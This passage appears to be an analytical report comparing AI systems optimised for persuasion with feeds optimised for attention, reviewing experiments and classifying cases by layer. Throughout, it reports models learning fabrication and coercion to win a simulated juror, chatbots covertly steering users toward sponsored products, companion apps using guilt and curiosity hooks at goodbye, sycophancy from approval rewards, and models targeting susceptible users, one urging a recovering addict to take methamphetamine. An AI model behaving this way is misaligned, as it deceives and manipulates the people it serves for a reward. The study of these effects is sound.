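The researchers tried several corrections. The most direct was to subtract 0.3 from the reward for each kind of prohibited strategy that appeared in a trial:

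$$r=\mu_3-\mu_0+0.1\,r_f-0.3\sum_k x_k.$$

Here $\mu_3$ is the juror's belief after the third round, $r_f$ is the formatting score, and $x_k$ is 1 if the prosecutor used prohibited strategy $k$ and 0 otherwise. A prosecutor can gain at most 0.9 from a stubborn juror, so using three prohibited strategies would cancel the gain.

After 200 steps, the penalty reduced the number of prohibited strategies by about 56%, but the shift in belief improved by only about 27%. Results were better when the models first learned from acceptable conversations generated by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model. Prohibited strategies then fell by 72% for the smaller model, and its shift in belief improved by 31%. For the larger model, the figures were 61% and 49%. Coercion fell more than distortion of the facts.

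Two other corrections were much less effective. Written guidance on prohibited strategies helped at first, but its effect faded when training rewarded only the change in belief. Models trained to detect fabricated evidence became almost perfect at it, but they used about as many prohibited strategies as before.

An important limitation of these results is that the juror was a language model rather than a person. In the British experiments, telling a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive to people, and selecting replies by predicted belief change reduced accuracy only slightly. People may reward fabrication less than a language model does, or selecting among a dozen replies may be a weaker form of optimisation than training. The model that served as juror also checked for prohibited strategies, so the penalty may have partly trained the prosecutors to avoid what that model classified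 as misconduct.

### Debaters and canvassers

A chatbot that moves opinions by ten points may still be less persuasive than a skilled person. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the two using the same 100-point scale and ten British policy issues. Participants chatted by text without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

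| Persuader | Preparation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues seven days in advance | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, with the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
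| AI models | Instruction to provide information | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, and the best could win £1,000. The coaching tool showed them how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and what the AI would have written in their place. They made more factual claims afterwards, but they improved by only 1.0 point in the direct comparison, which could be due to chance.

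The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of about the debaters' length and made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from 37 to 12. The advantage can therefore be explained without assuming that the AI understood people better than the debaters did.

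Listeners were barely more likely to think a persuader had made things up when more of the persuader's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). An operator who trained a system on listeners' reactions would therefore get very little warning that the system was misinforming them.

The comparison favours AI in some respects. The researchers disabled copying and pasting and didn't let human persuaders type while they waited for a reply, whereas a real campaigner could prepare answers in advance. The persuaders were also strangers to their listeners. We can't tell from the results whether an AI would persuade people better than a friend or a canvasser on the doorstep would.

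### Lasting beliefs and actions

The effects shrank considerably over time. In the earlier experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the opinion experiments answered, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

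The remaining effect is small and its interval is wide (0.4 to 3.3), but it is evidence that some people had changed their minds, because participants who had only been polite would have had little reason to give the same answer months later. Still, reporting only the immediate result would overstate the lasting change almost sevenfold.

Actions need to be measured separately from beliefs, because a person can act without changing their mind. In the petition experiments described earlier, people could sign only by going to a separate website and entering their name and email address. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports that a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. The conversations increased signing mostly among people who already supported the cause, but changed attitudes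 mostly among those who didn't. A system rewarded only for changing beliefs would therefore get no reward for persuading a committed supporter to sign.

The finding that effects on attitudes and signatures were uncorrelated needs some caution, because the correlation of 0.05 comes from only 15 experimental conditions and has a 95% interval of about −0.5 to 0.5. How much people said they had learned provides better evidence that different things drive the two outcomes. It correlated strongly with the effect on attitudes (0.87) but not with the effect on signing (−0.15).

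Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also measured donations. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a text conversation with a canvasser or with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

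About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus and could no longer detect either effect. But the charity had kept the earlier donations. Fading effects matter less to an operator who needs only one action, such as a donation today or a vote tomorrow, than to one who wants to change what people believe. Giving up a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice, so the results don't show that an AI could triple people's regular donations.

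### Assistants that favour a sponsor

OpenAI has promised that advertising doesn't influence ChatGPT's answers. Experiments with sponsored recommendations show what could happen if a company let advertising influence its assistant's answers.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue. They could then keep the book or take $1. The software randomly designated one book in five as sponsored, so people choosing without influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The last column of the table shows how accurately people identified the promoted books, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

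| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

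Changing from a search page to a chatbot made little difference to the share of people choosing a sponsored book, but instructing the chatbot to persuade raised it from 26.8% to 61.2%. Only 22.3% of people with the openly persuasive chatbot and 14.6% of those with the covert one reported noticing any bias.

The chatbots often promoted sponsored books by making the alternatives look worse. They added caveats to books that weren't sponsored or described them in a few flat words. They rarely made outright false claims, so a rule against false advertising would miss much of their influence.

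Labels and a warning reduced the share choosing sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, but the reduction wasn't statistically significant. The published standard errors imply a confidence interval from a reduction of about 12.5 points to an increase of about 1, so the labels may still have helped a fair number of people. Even with a reduction of 12.5 points, nearly half of users would choose a sponsored book.

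Salvi and colleagues found that people kept sponsored and other books at similar rates, and concluded that the chatbots created genuine conviction. That conclusion may be too strong, because between 61% and 70% of people in each condition preferred $1 to the book they had chosen, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Many participants apparently didn't care much which book they chose, which would make them easy to steer.

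When the researchers revealed the experiment's purpose, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasive condition. Only about a third had initially kept their book, so this was roughly one in seven of those people, though the researchers call the drop modest. The chatbots also shifted demand between books without increasing the overall share of people who kept one, which would benefit a sponsor more than the shop.

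Other experiments have had similar results. ProMarket describes a laboratory study in which 265 people had €15 to spend on clothing from Amazon and could keep whatever they didn't spend. People who used ChatGPT or Google's Gemini spent more than those who searched in the usual way, and people whose assistant had instructions to favour expensive products spent the most. The ordinary assistants had no such instructions, so their influence on spending was apparently a side effect.

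Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, describe research on chatbots that work personalised product advertising into their replies. According to the Fast Company Middle East version of their article, they had 179 people do everyday tasks with one of three chatbots: an ordinary one, one with undisclosed ads or one with labelled ads. Half of the people who received labelled ads said they hadn't noticed them. If the groups were about equal in size, each had about sixty people, so the true share could easily be 40% or 60%. But the result fits with the low detection scores in the book experiment.

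Users can apparently protect themselves from biased recommendations by asking for a neutral comparison first. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested language models whose instructions hinted that they should favour a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative. Ten open models recommended it 46.9% of the time on average. When the user's message first asked for a neutral comparison table, the figure fell to 1.0%. No human users took part, and someone who doesn't suspect bias has little reason to ask for a table.

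### Why sales are harder to measure than choices

Everyone in the book experiment had to choose a book, so 400 people per condition were enough to detect a large effect. In a real shop, most people buy nothing in a given week and a few spend a great deal. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, examined 25 large field experiments with American retailers and brokerages, involving $2.8 million of digital advertising in total. The standard deviation of sales per person was commonly ten times the average.

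An example shows why this is such a problem. Suppose customers spend $10 each on average during a one-week campaign, with a standard deviation of $100. The advertising costs 20 cents per person, and the shop keeps half of its revenue as profit. The campaign breaks even if it raises sales by 40 cents per person. To have an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the 5% level, the shop needs

$$n=2\times2.8^2\times\left(\frac{100}{0.40}\right)^2\approx 980{,}000$$

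people in each group. Telling a campaign that breaks even from one that returns 50% on its cost means detecting a difference of 20 cents, which takes four times as many people, or almost 8 million in total.

In the experiments Lewis and Rao analysed, the median confidence interval for the return on advertising was more than 100 percentage points wide. They calculate that an informative experiment can easily need more than 10 million person-weeks of data. Their earlier draft, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), explains that an effect can still be profitable when it is tiny compared with the variation in sales.

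A small trial of a persuasive shopping assistant could therefore find no significant increase in sales even if the assistant was quite effective. Comparing users with non-users without randomly assigning them would be even less reliable. In the example above, if the assistant's users would have spent just 4% more than other customers anyway, an assistant with no effect would appear to pay for itself. Examiners should look for outcomes the assistant influences more directly, such as which product people choose after asking for advice, although not everyone who chooses a product will buy it.

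### Paid participants and ordinary users

All of the experiments on political opinion used paid participants. In those by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, though, participants could leave after two turns without losing their fee, and they continued for seven on average. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the AI's advantage was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups. That result is good evidence that many kinds of people can be persuaded once they are in a conversation, but not that they would start one.

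Suppose a campaign invites a million voters to talk with its chatbot, and one in a hundred holds a full conversation. If the chatbot moves them by 13 points, the average shift among everyone invited is 0.13 points. If 14% of the effect lasts, as in the follow-up survey, the average shift some months later is about 0.02 points. The people who accept might also be easier or harder to persuade than paid participants. For such a campaign, finding willing listeners could matter much more than improving the chatbot's arguments.

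Getting people to talk with persuasive AI systems may become less of an obstacle. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for text conversations with the public, and note that hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes to discuss politics. When the earlier experiments appeared in *Science* in 2025, AISI saw little evidence that anyone was using such systems for malicious persuasion at scale. It remains unclear how many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political arguments with them.

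Shopping is different because people ask for the advice. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, followed people who had agreed to share their browsing and their ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini conversations. They looked at cases where an assistant recommended a brand that the person hadn't recently searched for or visited. In the following week, 7.2% searched for the brand on Google, compared with 2.9% in similar earlier periods. The share visiting the brand's own site rose from 3.1% to 5.5%, and the share visiting its pages at retailers rose from 0.8% to 1.8%.

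These assistants were not, as far as anyone knows, trying to sell the brands, so the figures don't show what a persuasive assistant could achieve. They do suggest that most ordinary users don't look up a brand an assistant recommends. Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, which sells this kind of measurement, and they don't disclose how many people they followed. They didn't randomly assign the recommendations, and their data doesn't include purchases. Brands in the same category that the assistant hadn't mentioned gained much less, so a general interest in shopping can't explain most of the increase. But someone who already had a particular brand in mind might have steered the conversation towards it.

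## Classifying systems that do both

Many systems optimise for attention and persuasion at once, usually because different people tune different parts of them. For example, an influencer earns a commission when her followers buy a face cream, while the video app that hosts her earns more when they keep watching. The system as a whole fits both categories, so it is more useful to split it into *layers*, parts that one party can tune without the others' consent, and classify each layer separately.

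### The layer method

Four layers are common, though few systems have all of them:

- **Author.** Whoever makes the message, such as an influencer, a page owner or a language model.
- **Ranking system.** The software that chooses who sees which message.
- **Assistant.** The chatbot that replies to the user.
- **Advertiser.** Whoever pays for a result, including political sponsors and charities.

For each layer, the examiner records who optimises it, for what reward, and whose beliefs change. If beliefs change, the unchangeable-user test helps show whether the change increases that layer's reward.

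In the face cream example, the manufacturer is the advertiser and wants purchases, so its layer is optimised for persuasion. The influencer, who is the author, receives a commission and a share of the app's advertising revenue, so she has reasons both to sell to viewers and to keep them watching. The app's engineers tune the ranking system for viewing time, and the app earns nothing extra if a viewer buys the cream. This would change if the app took a cut of each sale. The viewer may come to believe that the cream works. The influencer's beliefs may also change if she notices that videos about her divorce sell more cream than videos about skin.

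Effects are harder than aims to divide between layers. If the video sells 100 jars but would have sold none without the ranking system, both the video and the ranking have an incremental effect of 100 jars, although only 100 jars were sold. Researchers therefore change one layer and leave the rest alone. The X experiment changed the ranking system. In the podcast *What's Influencing Politics Online?*, DiResta, Lubin and colleagues (2026) compared it with an experiment that changed which authors people followed, and discussed the algorithm and the trusted voices on the platform as separate layers of influence.

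### Political creators on attention-seeking platforms

*How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which Lubin co-wrote, reports the experiment on creators. The researchers recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and followed them from August 2024 until after the presidential election. Software recommended five creators to each participant in the main groups, drawn from one of three pools of 20. Creators in the first pool made mostly political videos from a progressive viewpoint (77% of their videos were political). Those in the second made mostly apolitical videos with occasional progressive content (20% were political). Those in the third were non-political, although a language model still classified 10% of their videos as broadly political. One comparison group received no recommendations, and another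 received similar progressive messages by text and email.

The researchers also randomly varied the encouragement. Some people received only the recommendations, some also received $1 for each creator they followed, and some could earn $20 in each of nine fortnightly quizzes. The quiz questions avoided politics so that they wouldn't teach participants the political messages. Only the quizzes produced heavy viewing, of about 11 to 15 videos per creator, so the main results concern the quiz group.

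Shortly before the election, people assigned to either progressive pool held policy views about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than those of people assigned to non-political creators. In January, their donations still favoured liberal over conservative causes by about 10 percentage points more than the comparison groups' did. People assigned to the mostly political creators were also several percentage points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris. There was no detectable increase in turnout, protest or other political participation.

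The mostly apolitical creators had about as much effect as the political ones, even though they posted far fewer political videos. Someone who watched 12 videos from each of five creators would have seen about 12 political videos if the creators were mostly apolitical and 46 if they were political. Chmel and colleagues attribute the similar effect to trust, since participants found the mostly apolitical creators more informative and trustworthy. But the two groups of creators differed in other ways, and the researchers did not randomly assign trust. The result is still a good reason not to measure a persuader's influence by counting political posts.

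The persuasive aim is easiest to find in the advertiser layer. The Better Internet Initiative, a fellowship programme, paid all of the mostly apolitical creators and six of the political ones to make about ten videos each on subjects such as health and climate change. It checked the facts and kept the videos non-partisan. *How Social Media Influencers Shape the Politics of Young Adults* (Chmel, Kim and Marshall, 2024), the experiment's advance registration, nevertheless described the videos as "progressive narrative change messages", which suggests an aim to change how viewers understand politics.

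The programme paid creators to make videos, regardless of how many people they persuaded. Creators also earn money from brand deals, commissions and shares of advertising revenue. They need an audience for these, which can discourage them from talking about politics. Chmel and colleagues cite research by Kim and York, which found that loyal followers disengaged from Instagram influencers who suddenly became political after the Israel–Hamas conflict began.

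Participants assigned to non-political creators became more conservative, though no one had aimed for this. Chmel and colleagues think the quizzes led these mostly liberal participants to spend more time on platforms where right-leaning content was doing well. If so, the shift was a side effect of the extra attention they gave those platforms. The evidence for this explanation is thin because the YouTube videos participants watched were politically balanced on average, but Instagram and TikTok may have been different.

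Paying people to watch also makes the results harder to apply to ordinary followers. Participants watched their assigned creators on YouTube 9.5 times as much in weeks when a quiz was open. Chmel and colleagues argue that people who choose a creator form a stronger attachment, so the true influence may be larger. It could also be smaller if followers choose creators who already share their opinions. Lubin and another co-author came from the programme under study, but only the academic authors handled the data.

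### Political pages without a political aim

Political content can also come from people who don't care what readers believe. Craig Silverman and Lawrence Alexander of BuzzFeed News reported in 2016 that people in the Macedonian town of Veles were running at least 140 websites about American politics and using Facebook pages to send readers to them. Several of the young owners said they didn't care about Donald Trump. They earned advertising revenue when Americans clicked. Some had tried articles favouring Bernie Sanders or the left, but nothing spread as well as pro-Trump material.

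These owners had in effect tested whether they were optimising for attention or persuasion. Someone optimising for attention would have switched to supporting Sanders when he drew more clicks, but a campaigner for Trump would not have. Readers' beliefs may well have changed, but the owners earned the same from a click whether it came from a convert, a lifelong supporter or an outraged opponent.

Facebook's ranking system mattered at least as much as the people who wrote the posts. In 2021, Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* on an internal Facebook document about troll farms, groups that run pages under false identities and post whatever provokes a reaction. By late 2019, their pages were reaching about 140 million Americans a month, three-quarters of whom had never followed any of the pages. Facebook's software showed them the posts because it predicted that they would respond.

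An examiner can't infer the aim from the posts, because Russia's Internet Research Agency ran similar-looking pages in 2016 for political purposes. Better evidence would be who pays the writers and what they do when their political message stops attracting readers.

### Farewell messages in companion apps

A system can also win attention by influencing users' feelings. AI companions are chatbots that companies offer as friends, partners or confidants. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular companion apps respond when someone says goodbye. For each app, they ran 200 conversations in which GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a farewell.

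They judged 374 of the 1,200 replies to be emotionally manipulative. The paper's headline figure of 37% leaves out Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, which produced no such replies. In the other five apps, the share ranged from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon (34%);
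- implying that the companion will suffer (21%);
- pressing the user to answer a question (20%);
- hinting at something the user will miss (16%);
- describing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm (13%);
- carrying on as though the user hadn't said goodbye (3%).

To measure the effect, the researchers built a companion and had 1,161 adults chat with it for 15 minutes, then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a plain farewell or one of the first five tactics, and participants could leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read such an exchange and rated their likely reactions on 100-point scales. The table combines the two experiments.

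| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intent to quit the app | Intent to criticise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 35 |
| Hint of something to miss | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 36 |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 67 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 39 |
| Companion will suffer | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 62 |

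The reported increase of up to 14 times is in the number of messages, which rose from 0.23 to 3.60 when the companion hinted at something the user would miss. Time spent rose less, by 82 seconds. In another experiment, the same hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to require much of a relationship.

Curiosity explained much of the response to the hint, and anger helped to explain the extra messages after all five tactics. People didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them people repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. One participant wrote only "weirdo...", which an operator's software would also record as engagement.

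Physical restraint and claims that the companion would suffer caused the most resentment, including a stronger belief that the company deserved to be sued. The hint was the most effective tactic, yet it didn't detectably increase people's intention to quit or complain, even though they rated it as more manipulative than a plain farewell. A company that tracked only complaints and cancellations might therefore remove the first two tactics and keep the hint. These ratings came from people who imagined a single exchange, so users who receive the same hint every night might react differently.

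It is less clear what the companion was rewarded for than what effect it has. These apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, which gives their owners a reason to prolong conversations. However, De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the tactics came from training, the developers' instructions or somewhere else. Users write the characters in Character.ai, so a boyfriend character may grab the user's arm because someone wrote him to be possessive. This explanation is less plausible for Replika, which offers a single companion and used the tactics at a rate of 31%.

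If the owners do reward longer conversations, they indirectly reward changing users' feelings, because the tactics work almost entirely by making people curious or angry enough to reply. Unlike the attachment in the earlier video example, these feelings may last only a minute or two.

### Assistants trained on users' approval

A chatbot's developers can also reward it when users approve of its replies. OpenAI did this in its 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

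OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no launch test for sycophancy, and users in its comparison trials seemed to like the new version, so the launch metrics did not reveal the sycophancy that the training reward had encouraged.

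Optimising for approval doesn't fit neatly into either category. It is closer to optimising for attention, because a thumbs-up records a reaction to a reply, much as a like records a reaction to a post, and OpenAI had not chosen a belief for users to adopt. But sycophancy can affect beliefs by making people more confident of what they already think. If a supporter and an opponent of nuclear power each grow more certain, their average opinion stays the same. An examiner who measured only the average would miss the change, so they should also measure how far apart people's answers are.

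In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and travel bookings. The models learned to manipulate or deceive users when this brought better ratings. One encouraged a fictional recovering addict to take a small amount of methamphetamine to get through the week. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving acceptably with the others.

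An invented example shows why targeting pays. Say honest replies get a thumbs-up from 60% of users. Manipulative replies get one from 90% of susceptible users but only 20% of everyone else. If 2% of users are susceptible, the approval rates are:

- **Never manipulate:** 60%.
- **Manipulate everyone:** 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 20% = 21.4%.
- **Manipulate only susceptible users:** 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 60% = 60.6%.

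The gain of 0.6 percentage points would be easy to miss when comparing two versions. But the training compares replies within conversations, where the 30-point difference for susceptible users is large enough to learn from. A safety check of 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of including no susceptible users.

Williams and colleagues tried further safety training and used other models to filter out bad conversations. These measures helped in some settings but failed in others, and sometimes left subtler forms of manipulation. Because the users were simulated, we can't tell from the results how often ordinary ratings would teach a model to target people. In the GPT-4o episode, a company did use such ratings as a reward, but the episode doesn't show that its model singled out susceptible users.

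### One training method, three rewards

In companion apps and ChatGPT, the reward is mixed up with many other features of a product. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, instead applied the same training methods to three tasks: selling products, winning votes and attracting engagement on social media. Their title refers to the claim that models become more competitive at the cost of becoming less honest or safe. The procedure had five steps:

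1. The researchers collected 1,024 source texts for each task: descriptions of electronic goods, biographies of political candidates or news articles.
2. A language model wrote two messages about each text, with instructions to remain truthful. The models were small open versions of Qwen and Llama.
3. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 audience members with different personalities. Each commented on the two messages and chose one.
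4. The researchers trained the writer to produce messages like the one that the majority preferred.
5. They tested the trained writer on 1,024 new texts, and had GPT-4o look for harmful content in its messages.

In *rejection fine-tuning*, the writer learned only from the winning messages. In *text feedback*, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. Training minimised

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\pi_\theta(m_y\mid a)-\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{20}\log\pi_\theta(t_i\mid a,m_1,m_2),$$

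averaged over the source texts. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to a piece of writing, $a$ is the source text, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two messages, $m_y$ is the winner, and $t_i$ is the comment by audience member $i$. Rejection fine-tuning corresponds to $\lambda=0$ and text feedback to $\lambda=1$.

The sales and election tasks optimise for persuasion, because they rewarded the choice of a product or candidate. The social media task optimises for attention, although it rewarded a simulated reader's preference between two posts rather than clicks or viewing time. The table shows the share of messages with each kind of harmful content before and after training with text feedback.

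| Task and harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

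The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is for Qwen, whose false posts rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024 after training. The accompanying "7.5% engagement boost" means that the trained Qwen won 57.5% of its contests with the original, when an equally good model would win 50%.

Some of the other headline figures combine results from different models or training methods. The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more election disinformation, but the gain comes from Llama and the increase in disinformation from Qwen. The Qwen model with that increase gained only 2.4 percentage points. The 6.3% gain in sales and the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation both come from Llama, but from different training methods.

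The engagement result shows that rewarding attention can increase falsehood even when nobody has chosen a belief to promote, but not that rewarding attention is more dangerous than rewarding persuasion. Qwen's relative increase is large partly because so few of its posts contained disinformation before training, and Llama produced less disinformation after training. Averaged across the two models, disinformation rose from 4.7% to 5.2% on social media and from 5.4% to 6.8% in elections. The source texts also differed, and staying accurate may be easier when writing about a news article than about a candidate's policies.

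El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described by age, income and other demographic details instead of by personality. The models again became better at winning contests, but the average change in disinformation was only +9.2% on social media and about zero in elections. Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation increased on average with both audiences. If anything, the harms were more consistent in the two persuasion tasks than on social media.

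Like the simulated juror in the courtroom experiments, these audiences may reward invention more than people would, especially since they could not check the messages against the source. El and Zou tested the gains on people only for sales. Participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This confirms that training with simulated audiences improved sales writing, but El and Zou did not test whether people would reward the same inventions in news posts.

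The counts of disinformation include minor errors as well as what look like deliberate lies. One trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the figure in the source was at least 78. This change is unlikely to attract more readers, so some of the increase may come from errors that the reward simply did not discourage. Another trained model described a watch case as silicone, although silicone was not in the product description. That claim could plausibly help sell the case.

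### The cases layer by layer

The table applies the layer method to these cases.

| Case | Layer and who optimises it | Reward | Whose beliefs change | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political creators | Advertiser: the Better Internet Initiative | Changed understanding of policy, judging by the registration | Viewers' | Persuasion |
| | Author: the creators | Audience, brand deals and commissions | Viewers' | Both |
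| | Ranking system: the platforms | Engagement | Possibly heavier users', as a side effect | Attention |
| Political pages from Veles | Author: the page owners | Advertising revenue from clicks | Possibly readers', as a side effect | Attention |
| | Ranking system: Facebook | Predicted interactions | Possibly readers', as a side effect | Attention |
| Companion apps | Assistant: the app companies | Probably longer use, but undocumented | Users' feelings change briefly; lasting beliefs not measured | Attention, provisionally |
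| | Author: users who write characters | Unknown | Not measured | Unclassified |
| GPT-4o update | Assistant: OpenAI | User ratings, among other signals | Possibly users', towards what they already think | Approval, closer to attention |
| Williams and colleagues' models | Assistant: the researchers | Ratings from simulated users | Nobody's, as the users were simulated | Approval, closer to attention |
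| *Moloch's Bargain*, sales and elections | Author: the researchers | Choices by simulated buyers and voters | Nobody's, as the audience was simulated | Persuasion |
| *Moloch's Bargain*, social media | Author: the researchers | Choices by simulated readers | Nobody's, as the audience was simulated | Attention |

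## Judging which is the greater risk to beliefs and agency

An examiner can't tell from a system's classification how much damage it could do. A small effect on many people may matter more than a large effect on a few, and a product can ruin someone's evenings without changing any of their beliefs. The table applies seven criteria to the kinds of system that the earlier experiments tested.

| Criterion | Feeds optimised for attention | AI optimised for persuasion |
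|---|---|---|
| **Size:** how far does each user move? | Small or undetectable in most experiments | Often about ten points on a 100-point scale after one conversation |
| **Reach:** how many people use it? | Very many | Unknown, probably few so far |
| **Duration:** how long does the change last? | Unknown, though exposure can continue for years | Most of it fades within months |
| **Common direction:** do people move the same way? | Sometimes, as on X in 2023 | Yes, if it works as intended |
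| **Concealment:** do people know what is influencing them? | They know that software picks the posts, but seldom why | Often not, if an assistant secretly favours a sponsor |
| **Reversibility:** can people undo the change? | Switching X's algorithm off had no detectable effect on opinions | Few people gave up a promoted book when they learned the experiment's purpose |
| **Control of the aim:** who chooses the direction? | Often nobody, though the owner could | The operator or its customer |

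How long an influence lasts doesn't always match how hard it is to reverse. If a chatbot persuades a woman to donate to a charity, she may lose interest in the charity within a month, but she won't get her money back. A man may believe for twenty years that crime is rising, then drop the belief the first time he sees the statistics.

Whether influence pushes people in the same direction matters most for decisions they make together. If a feed turns 1,000 people against nuclear power and 1,000 others in favour of it, a referendum on the subject will have the same result as before, although 2,000 people may now hold their view for bad reasons.

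Judging the risk means considering what a system's owner could do with it, as well as what its current reward favours. A company whose chatbot argues for nuclear power can tell it to argue against nuclear power tomorrow. A feed tuned only for viewing time has no setting for which side to favour, but its owner could add a rule that promotes posts from one side.

No one can combine the criteria into a single score without deciding how many lost evenings are as bad as one false belief.

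### Beliefs and agency can suffer separately

A system harms someone's beliefs if it leaves her with more false or badly supported ones, but it can harm her agency without harming her beliefs. Suppose a chatbot persuades a man to get vaccinated by inventing a neighbour who died of measles. He may end up with a true belief about the vaccine, but he has acted on a reason he would reject if he knew it was invented. A feed that keeps a student watching accurate history documentaries until two in the morning improves her beliefs, but it also keeps her from going to sleep when she had planned to.

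Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write on the ethics of technology, explain the vaccine case in terms of what the chatbot hides. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) summarises their account. Rational persuasion uses arguments the listener can inspect, so she understands how and why her belief changed and can endorse the new one as her own. Manipulation covertly exploits weaknesses in how she makes decisions. If she later reflects on what she did, she can't make sense of her own motives and feels someone has "played" her.

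This account suggests a practical test, which is to tell people exactly how a system influenced them and then ask whether they stand by their decision. The book experiment came close to this. Most people who had kept their book still wanted it, though they may not have cared enough to change their minds.

The test is harder to apply to a chatbot that gives twenty true facts in favour of nuclear power and leaves out every serious objection. The listener can explain why she changed her mind, but she doesn't know what she would have thought after a fair discussion. Jones and Bergen use selective presentation of facts as an example of why there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation. This matters because the most persuasive chatbots in the British experiments succeeded mainly by making a great many claims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and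 colleagues, 2026), a research review guided by over 100 experts, also describes the distinction as contentious in practice.

Concealment doesn't explain the student's lost sleep. She knows perfectly well that the app wants her to keep watching. James Williams, a former Google strategist who turned to philosophy, is more helpful here. In *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018) he treats attention as the means by which people direct their lives, and distinguishes three levels of it:

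- **Spotlight** is the ability to stay with a task. A woman opens a video app to learn a guitar chord and watches something else for forty minutes.
- **Starlight** is the ability to steer by longer-term goals. She wants to be a musician, but she spends most evenings watching other people play.
- **Daylight** is the ability to reflect and reason, which people need to decide what their goals should be. She no longer asks herself whether she wants to be a musician at all.

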